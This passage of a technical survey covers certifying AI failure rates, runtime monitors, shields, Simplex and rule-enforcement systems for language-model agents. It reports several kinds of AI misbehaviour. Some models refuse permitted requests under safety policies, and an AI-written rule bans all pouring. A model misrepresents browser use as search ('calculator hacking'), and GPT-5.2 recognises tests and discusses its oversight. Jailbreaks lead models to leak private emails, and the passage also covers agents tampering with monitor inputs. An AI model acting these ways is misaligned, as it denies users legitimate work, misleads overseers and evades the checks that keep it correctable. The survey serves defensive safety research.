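$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. Many papers report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends. A test of 3,000 runs with no failures then gives an upper limit of 0.12%.

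Choosing the best of several candidates weakens the bound, because the winner may have scored well by chance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this in guardrail prompts, the instructions given to a model that screens messages for attacks. It divides the permitted chance that the bound is wrong by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 0.05 becomes 0.0025, and the bound after a test with no failures doubles to about $6/n$.

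### Conformal prediction

Counting failures needs a pass or fail for each run. Conformal prediction works with numerical errors instead, and gives a range that will probably contain the next answer. For a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, the steps are:

1. Collect $m$ calibration images that played no part in training, with the true distances.
2. Score each image by the size of the network's error.
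3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Pick a rank $\ell$ and call the score at that rank $q$.
5. For each new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus $q$.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{new error} \le q) \;\ge\; \frac{\ell}{m+1}.$$

When the range uses the 95th smallest error from 99 calibration images, it contains the true distance with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The error on the new image is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement. It does not hold when the calibration images come from summer and the new image comes from winter.

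The 95% is also an average. If one image in ten shows a night scene, the range could be right 99% of the time by day and only 60% at night.

Verifiers use the same idea on networks too large for exact analysis. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes how it works in NNV, a MATLAB tool that came fifth in the 2026 competition. NNV samples inputs from the permitted region and trains a simpler surrogate to imitate the network. It then uses conformal prediction to bound the surrogate's error, which gives a set that probably contains the real network's output. If the set contains no unsafe outputs, NNV reports that the property holds. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a simpler version that uses no surrogate and produces a box-shaped set.

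Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, an object detector, using 9,230 calibration samples per property. With 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration sample, at least 99.9% of new inputs give outputs inside the set. The binomial formula gives 9,230 as the smallest calibration set that supports this guarantee when one score is allowed to exceed $q$. They tested three of the benchmark's 72 properties, and NNV confirmed all three in about two minutes each.

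"Holds" is a weaker guarantee here than it is from a sound verifier because, as Tumlin and colleagues point out, the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. A random change to an image rarely resembles the change an attacker would look for, so a property can pass this test and still have a counterexample that an attack finds easily.

### Certified rates for language models

Chaudhary and colleagues used their specification language Lumos to test two models that answer questions about driving scenes, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A simulator drew the scenes from small distributions, for example a road with or without a barrier ahead, in clear weather or heavy rain. Each specification used 200 samples. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

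| Question | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a building in the way? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Is a building in the way? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

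Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's collapse on right turns in the rain, where the correct answer is always "yes". In the example they print, the model gives a wrong but cautious answer, advising against turning because visibility is poor. Llava's results on stopping are more worrying because its errors include telling a vehicle to drive on towards a barrier.

They also measured how often models leak private email addresses when random combinations of jailbreak instructions precede the request. For each of ten requests, they drew 50 prompts and passed each one to BEAVER, a verifier that bounds the probability of a leak over every reply the model could generate. On average, the probability of keeping the address private was between 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 (3B) and between 52% and 76% for Qwen-3 (4B), so Qwen-3's average probability of a leak was at least 24%.

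When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one ordinary reply per prompt, both models appeared to protect the address 94% to 99% of the time. They attribute the difference to the default settings for generating replies, so those settings also belong in the specification. *BEAVER* (2025) reports that in a similar test of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each model, at 95% confidence.

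Work in 2026 has extended these methods. *C-SafeGen* (2026) aims to certify all model configurations whose safety risk stays below a chosen threshold. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible replies to a single prompt. They treat harmlessness as a safety property, so as soon as a partial reply contains something harmful, the program can add the whole branch's probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, with no margin of error apart from mistakes in judging harm.

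With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a question about explosives, ordinary sampling could only place Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply between 0 and about 26%. The search raised the lower bound to at most $3 \times 10^{-14}$. For Llama 3.2 (3B) and a more openly malicious question, the lower bound reached $6 \times 10^{-7}$. These bounds prove that the models can produce a harmful reply, but they can't show that a model is safe enough.

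Conversations are harder to bound because the guarantee for the whole conversation weakens with each turn. If a model is safe with probability at least 0.99 on every turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only a 0.61 chance that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a tighter bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation, but its guarantee covers only small, bounded changes to the input.

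### The distribution is part of the specification

A failure rate applies only to the mix of conversations in the test. If the refund agent mishandles 0.01% of routine requests and 2% of disputed ones, its overall failure rate is 0.05% when disputes make up 2% of the traffic. If a bad batch of kettles pushes disputes up to 20%, the rate rises to 0.41%, although the agent hasn't changed.

Rewording a request can change a model's failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. The estimate was 19% for the worst paraphrase, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

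An adversary chooses prompts rather than drawing them from the distribution. If one prompt in 10,000 makes the agent overpay, a fraudster who finds it can send it every day. Repeating the same request also helps an attacker. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's single most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

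Dependence between runs makes a test look larger than it is. If 3,000 test conversations are slight variations on 30 scripts, and every variation of a script passes or fails together, the test is equivalent to 30 independent runs. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, not 0.1%.

The bound also fails if a model behaves differently when tested, and drawing more samples from the same test doesn't fix this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. In its reasoning, the model discussed how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real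 traffic. These figures make it hard to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, though they don't measure any change in its behaviour.

### Searching for worse and rarer cases

Engineers can partly account for adversaries by searching for the worst case around each sample. For each sampled refund request, an engineer can try hundreds of wordings and count the request as failed if any of them causes an overpayment. The binomial formula still applies, but it now bounds the share of requests for which that search finds an overpayment. An attacker with a better search can cause overpayments on a larger share of requests than the bound.

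*PCA-DDReach* (2025) draws on robust conformal inference, which adjusts the error bound to allow for a shift in the distribution during use. Someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow for.

Importance sampling makes rare failures cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version $q$, which gives harmful replies much more often than the original model $p$. They sample $k$ replies $x_i$ from $q$ and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original was to produce it:

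$$\hat{p}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Take a harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version. It will appear about 50 times in 500 samples, each time with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate comes out at about one in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 tries.

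The estimates came from 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works badly if the unsafe version seldom fails in the way the original does. Nazeri and colleagues object that such methods produce estimates without a guarantee of accuracy. This criticism is fair if the estimate will be used in a safety claim, but it matters less when the aim is to find which requests need attention.

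*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model's behavior exceeds a set limit, using only the model's replies. The method finds the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generates more prompts that are at least as bad, takes the worst tenth of those, and so on. If a fifth of the prompts exceed the limit after three such rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. The paper tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models for excessively long replies, and some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from random numbers mapped to tokens, and the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of mapping. The paper therefore presents them as a controlled way to compare models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

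### Measuring before and after release

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take the test distribution from real use. They collect the beginnings of conversations that users had with an earlier model, generate the next reply with the new one, and have another model grade it. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results. Using real conversations also makes the tests harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real ones.

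The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but many rates hardly change between models. For GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rate did about as well overall. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates changed by at least half, where it was better in 8 of 11 categories.

Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked.

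They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it, assuming that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. With up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, the threshold is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

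Measurement has to continue after release, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. But an engineer who computes a new 95% bound every week should expect two or three of them to be wrong each year. Using a higher confidence level for each bound reduces that number.

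## Building a runtime monitor

A failure rate describes many runs together, so it can't show whether the refund agent is about to overpay the customer it is serving now. A runtime monitor can, because it checks the trace of a single run against a specification while the run is still going on. An engineer builds one in four steps:

1. Choose the events that the monitor receives, such as tool calls and their results.
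2. Write code that evaluates each basic statement in the specification at every event, for example "this call is a refund" or "the amount is at most 42 dollars".
3. Turn the formula into an automaton, or rewrite the formula after each event.
4. Report a verdict on the trace so far.

### From events to verdicts

The choice of events limits what the monitor can detect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, even those deep in the system. Likewise, if the shop's agent has a second tool that issues store credit, a monitor on the refund tool alone misses that credit.

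Xiao and colleagues evaluate statements about a tool call before the tool runs, and statements about its result when the tool returns. A monitor can therefore block a refund because the amount is too high, but it can't undo a call whose result breaks a rule.

An automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them according to which statements are true. For "no refund before approval", three states are enough: not yet approved, approved, and violated. The 42-dollar limit needs no extra states for different amounts, because the code from step 2 compares the numbers and passes the automaton only "true" or "false".

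Alternatively, the monitor can replace the formula after each event with what the rest of the run must satisfy. The refund rule requires an approval before any refund and caps each refund at 42 dollars. An approval permanently satisfies the first requirement and leaves only $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{amount} \le 42)$. If the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the remaining formula becomes false.

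An unfinished trace needs four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Every possible continuation satisfies the formula |
| Permanently violated | Every possible continuation violates it |
| Currently satisfied | The trace so far satisfies it, but some continuation would not |
| Currently violated | The trace so far violates it, but some continuation would satisfy it |

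Now add the rule that the agent eventually confirms every refund, $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{confirm})$. The two rules give different verdicts:

| Session so far | Refund rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| Approve, refund $50 | Permanently violated | Currently violated |
| Approve, refund $40 | Currently satisfied | Currently violated |
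| Approve, refund $40, confirm | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |

A monitor in front of the payment tool evaluates the 50-dollar refund before any money moves. It can reject the call and remove it from the trace, and the agent can then propose a 40-dollar refund. After that refund, the confirmation rule stays pending until the session ends. If there has been no confirmation by then, the current verdict becomes final and the agent has broken the rule.

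Rewriting can report a violation late. Suppose another rule forbids all confirmations once a customer closes their account, and a customer does so while a confirmation is pending. The remaining formula then contains $F\,\text{confirm} \wedge G\,\neg\text{confirm}$. No continuation can satisfy this, but simple rewriting doesn't reduce it to "false", so the monitor may report a pending duty until the session ends. Xiao and colleagues accept such delays because rewriting never reports a false violation and the computation per event doesn't grow with the length of the session. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing exact verdicts is PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Building an automaton in advance moves that work to before the run, but the automaton can be far larger than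 the formula.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider considers monitors that can only halt a system, and proves that they can enforce safety properties and no others. The argument has three parts:

- The monitor receives only the present run, so the rule must accept or reject each run on its own. Some secrecy rules can't do this. Whether a reply leaks a secret depends on whether the reply would have been different if the secret had been, which is a fact about runs that never happened.
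- The run may stop at any moment, and the monitor has no information about the future. It therefore can't allow an unacceptable trace in the hope that later actions will repair it.
- The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. "The agent eventually confirms every refund" fails the second, because a trace that ends just after a refund is unacceptable. Halting the agent there would make the violation permanent.

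Monitors that prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule than "no leaks", such as the ban on all emails once the scheduling agent has listed the calendar.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property. "Every customer gets a reply within a day" is a safety property, but the deadline can still pass after the monitor halts the agent. If the limit were ten actions instead of a day, the monitor could enforce it by halting the agent before the limit, although the customer would still have no reply.

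*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can hold actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable, then release them together. For example, it could hold each refund until the agent has written the confirmation, so that no refund is paid without one.

This technique enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when the trace so far is acceptable at infinitely many points in the run. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything eventually performs an audit". If every run ends, every property is a renewal property. To enforce one, the monitor must still be able to decide whether a trace is acceptable, and doing nothing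 must be acceptable.

A service that never stops is harder to monitor. Suppose each refund needs its own confirmation, and a new refund always begins before the agent confirms the previous one. The agent may eventually confirm every refund, but at least one is always pending, so a monitor that waits until none are pending never releases a payment.

Some actions can't be delayed because later steps depend on their results. A monitor can't hold back an email until it has read the customer's reply to it, and it can't hold back a payment if the confirmation has to quote a transaction number from the payment service. In the payment case, the monitor could let the payment through and, if necessary, send a standard confirmation itself.

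### Shields

Halting is rarely safe for a physical system. For example, a drone will fall if its controller stops. The monitor therefore has to replace a dangerous action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute in advance which actions are safe and call the resulting program a shield.

In one example, a controller learns by trial and error to run a hot-water tank cheaply. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

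Software treats this as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the controller chooses whether the valve is open. It finds the set $W$ of states from which the controller can avoid every violation, whatever the environment does. If $\delta(g, l, a)$ is the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $g$ after observing level $l$, the shield permits

$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}.$$

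The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in over three seconds, which would bring 94 litres to the forbidden 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before a closed valve may open again.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace only unsafe actions. The second design also works with a trained controller, but the shield must then stay in place permanently because the controller may still choose unsafe actions.

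The game needs only the facts that matter for safety, so it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the controller learns by itself. But the guarantee holds only if the real tank behaves as described. If a pressure surge pushed the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

### Simplex and the moment to switch

Simplex pairs a learned controller that is too complicated to verify with a simpler, verified fallback controller and a decision module that switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

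The decision module must switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states $R$ as safe states from which the fallback keeps the system in $R$ forever. Suppose that the module checks the state $x$ every $T$ seconds. If it leaves the learned controller in charge, it can't intervene until the next check, so every state that the system might reach before then must be recoverable:

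$$\text{Reach}_{[0,T]}(x) \subseteq R.$$

If the state $x$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, it can move no further than $LT$ between checks, so it is enough to switch whenever $x$ is within $LT$ of the border of $R$.

A robot that drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs $2^2/(2 \cdot 1) = 2$ metres to stop. If the module checks every half second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check, so the fallback must take over at any check that finds the wall less than 3 metres away. If the module lets the robot continue when the wall is 2.9 metres away, only 1.9 metres will be left at the next check, and the robot will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second despite full braking.

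*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Computing the recoverable states in advance, using reachable sets, took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While the robot drives, the module predicts where the proposed action will lead and looks up whether the fallback could recover from there. This takes 0.028 milliseconds on average, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

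In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one period ahead was enough. Across 4,000 runs with deliberately reversed steering, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The physical robot, also tested with injected faults, behaved differently. The table totals the results for three fallback arrangements on three circular paths.

| Prediction | Fallback takeovers | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation |
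|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds ahead | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds ahead | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds ahead | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds ahead | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to effects their equations omit, and suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays. The 0.75-second setting therefore comes from experiment, not from the proof. Even if the 70 takeovers were independent, finding no violations among them would allow a violation rate of about 4% at 95% confidence.

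Simplex can also protect against faulty perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car in which a simple LiDAR algorithm backs up the learned obstacle detector. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Engineers can derive a safe maximum speed from this. In the original design, the car stops whenever the algorithm finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned detector missed. The newer design first requests another action from the learned planner to avoid the obstacle, and uses the fallback only if that action fails the check too.

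### Predictive monitors and unfamiliar inputs

If a system has no precomputed set of recoverable states, a predictive monitor can forecast the next few states and raise an alarm if the forecast comes too close to a violation. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) scores each forecast with signal temporal logic and adjusts the alarm threshold to recent forecasting errors. If the forecast leaves a margin of 0.4 metres but recent forecasts were up to 0.6 metres too optimistic, the monitor should raise an alarm. It can measure a forecast's error only after the predicted period has passed, so the threshold lags behind sudden changes.

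*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) reports that forecasting a flight variable gave better warnings than checking its current value. The measured miss rate, the share of dangerous cases without a warning, also stayed below the limit the designers had chosen.

Designers need recorded failures to guarantee a low miss rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a monitor that warns when the robot's state is close to a recorded failure. Under the paper's formula, guaranteeing a miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 recorded failures, and 1% requires at least 99. Lowering the miss rate also widens the warning zone, which can cause more false alarms.

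Designers who calibrate a monitor only on successful runs can limit false alarms but not missed failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the alarm threshold so that 90% of calibration runs stay below it. If those runs were all successful, about 10% of similar successful runs will trigger a false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that such a guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new runs to be exchangeable, a condition that a robot's first attempt at a new task may not meet.

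When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates are fairly low. Suppose that one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful runs. In 100,000 runs, it will detect 95 failures and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs warns when a system has left the conditions it was trained or tested for. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with nine kinds of artificial anomaly, sets each detector's threshold to catch at least 95% of anomalous moments, then measures the share of normal moments that also trigger it. A detector with no useful information would flag about 95% of normal moments too, so a high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

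The more often a monitor runs its check, the more false alarms it raises. At 20 checks per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks means a false alarm about every eight minutes. For this reason, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures the average time between false alarms and how long the detector takes to flag a real change.

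Unfamiliar inputs are also not necessarily dangerous, since a robot may handle a cup of a new colour well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore proposes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the robot's planned actions are uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses failures in which the robot has low uncertainty about a wrong action.

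### How monitors fail

A monitor can't respond to a variable that it doesn't receive. If a wet floor makes the delivery robot's wheels slip and the monitor has no measure of slip, the robot's position and heading may look recoverable when they aren't. The system being checked must also be unable to tamper with the values the monitor receives. For example, an agent that can write to the approval record could approve its own refunds.

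An alarm can be correct but too late. If a robot drops a glass and the monitor reacts two seconds later, a test that only counts detected failures will record a success. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of each alarm with the human-labeled start of the failure. Speed alone isn't a good measure, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run is never late.

A monitor gives wrong verdicts when its perception is wrong, however carefully engineers have built its automaton. The rover monitor of Mavridou and colleagues uses an image model to recognise a traffic cone. With the rule "the rover eventually reaches a cone", a single misread image would permanently set the verdict to "satisfied". Ordinary measurements can also cause wrong verdicts. The delivery robot uses nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply its path bends. Using many waypoints smooths out noise but can hide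 a sharp bend, so the monitor misses dangers, while using few causes false alarms.

The fallback may also be unsafe in the situation where it takes over. A full stop protects a car from an obstacle ahead but is dangerous on a railway crossing. A quadcopter that hovers after every alert may run out of battery. Blocking a refund is harmful if the agent has already told the customer the money is on its way.

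Finally, the fallback may not run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module or the fallback, the system loses its protection, even if both programs are verified.

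## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

Most systems that enforce rules on language-model agents check each tool call after the model proposes it and before the surrounding software runs it, because the action happens only when the call runs. For example, if a refund agent writes "I have sent you 4,000 dollars", no money moves unless the software runs a call to the payment tool.

Tool calls are also easier to check than prose because they have a tool name and labelled arguments, such as an order number and an amount. An ordinary program can compare the amount with a limit. In customer-service tests, one check with ContrAgent, the contract system of Xiao and colleagues, typically took about a tenth of a millisecond. The rules refer to tools, not the model's internals, so they still apply if the shop switches to another model.

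### Five designs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language whose rules name a triggering event, the conditions to check and a response. A rule for the refund agent could be:

```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger refund
check
  amount_over(42)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

This rule pauses the agent until a person approves the refund. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. Developers supply conditions such as `amount_over` as Python functions. The language has no operators for the order of events, so "approval before refund" needs a function that searches the run for an approval. AgentSpec does not prove that such functions are correct.

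The researchers wrote rules from a benchmark's descriptions of risks and tested them on a simulated household robot. With the rules in force, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules for a coding agent flagged 333 programs, and human reviewers judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the robot's rules instead, one rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

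Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has operators such as "before" and "after", and its rules can read the shop's records. This simplified rule allows a refund on an order only if the agent has already identified a customer and that customer owns the order:

```
before(refund(order = o), True,
       c: identify_customer(email = .*),
       output(c) == state(owner_of(o)))
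```

Agent-C translates the rules $\Psi$ and the run so far, $\tau$, into first-order logic. When the model proposes a call $a$, a solver checks whether

$$\tau a \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable, meaning that the run could still obey every rule after this call. If the solver cannot show this, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, it goes back to the point where the model began to write the call and generates a different one. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities that this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

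*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that every call Agent-C releases leaves it possible to satisfy the rules. The agent therefore can't issue a refund that the rule above forbids. It can still fail to do something the rules require later, such as sending a confirmation, and the run then ends with an error.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function $p$, along with conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

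$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds before the function runs, $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. For example, $C_{\text{post}}$ might require the answer "deny" whenever the amount exceeds the authorised limit. The proof takes place before the agent starts work, and the function then checks every action.

The proof does not cover the function's inputs, which another language model extracts from the agent's text at runtime. If that model misreads 400 dollars as 40, the verified function applies its rule correctly to the input it receives and approves 40 dollars when the real amount is 400.

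On a benchmark of attacks against agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. A plain language-model judge with the same information also reduced it to zero, but agents completed 63% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 40% with the judge. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The benchmark is therefore evidence that the policy functions work, but not that proving them correct helps.

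*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to predict violations before they are imminent. It describes each moment of a run with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and uses recorded runs to estimate how often one combination follows another. In the paper's example, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 visits to the state "in the kitchen, stove off", so the estimated probability is 17%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run never becomes unsafe. If that chance is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, for example, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

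In household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. A strict version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. ProbGuard's theory limits the error in the predicted probability if there are enough recorded runs. The driving experiments in *ProbGuard* used 30 per scenario, far fewer than the theory requires, so they show only that the warnings can be useful in practice.

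ContrAgent turns temporal contracts into monitors. By default, it blocks a call that would break a contract and sends the agent a short explanation, for example that it must check the policy first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer alternative or refer it to a person. If the agent has not given a required confirmation by the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds it. Before deployment, software checks whether the contracts conflict with each other.

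| System | What the checker receives | Rule language | When it checks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the run so far | Trigger, conditions and response | Before actions, after changes of state and at the end | No formal guarantee |
| Agent-C | Calls, results and the tools' records | Ordering rules, translated into first-order logic | While the model generates a call | Each released call leaves the rules satisfiable |
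| VeriGuard | Arguments that a language model extracts | Python function with conditions | Before each action | The function meets its conditions |
| ProbGuard | A few true-or-false statements about the current state | Temporal logic with a probability threshold | At each step, ahead of a violation | A limit on prediction error, given enough recorded runs |
| ContrAgent | Calls, results, context and counters | Temporal contracts | Before a call and when its result returns | Repeatable verdicts with no false reports of a violation, although some reports may be late |

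### Tests on customer-service tasks

The SOPBench benchmark tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures. Xiao and colleagues used it to test an agent based on gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action.

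| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompted policy and the second model scored high on safety partly by refusing permitted requests. For procedures with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with contracts completed all of them. With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety under the prompted policy fell from 94% to 45%. Contracts kept safety at 98%, although success fell from 90% to 68%.

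Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs and may have a commercial interest in the result, since ContrAgent was originally based on Sponsio Labs' open-source software. The test also suited contracts particularly well, because SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints, and the researchers built the contracts from these. A shop with a policy in ordinary English would first have to translate it into constraints, and might make mistakes.

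The contracts did much worse on recorded runs than in the live test, where they reduced violations from 68% of forbidden tasks to 2%, preventing about 97% of violations. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts detected about 75% of them, and only 55% of the 95 from gemini-2.5-flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed violations to gaps in the contracts, not to misread events. The 98% safety score may therefore not carry over to other tasks, even within the same seven domains.

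*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports full conformance for Agent-C, meaning that no run broke the rules. The test used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The researchers themselves encoded the retail and airline policies, and added 17 tasks per domain in which a customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table shows results on the ordinary tasks.

| Model and domain | Obeyed the rules, without Agent-C | Obeyed and completed the task, without Agent-C | Obeyed and completed the task, with Agent-C |
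|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

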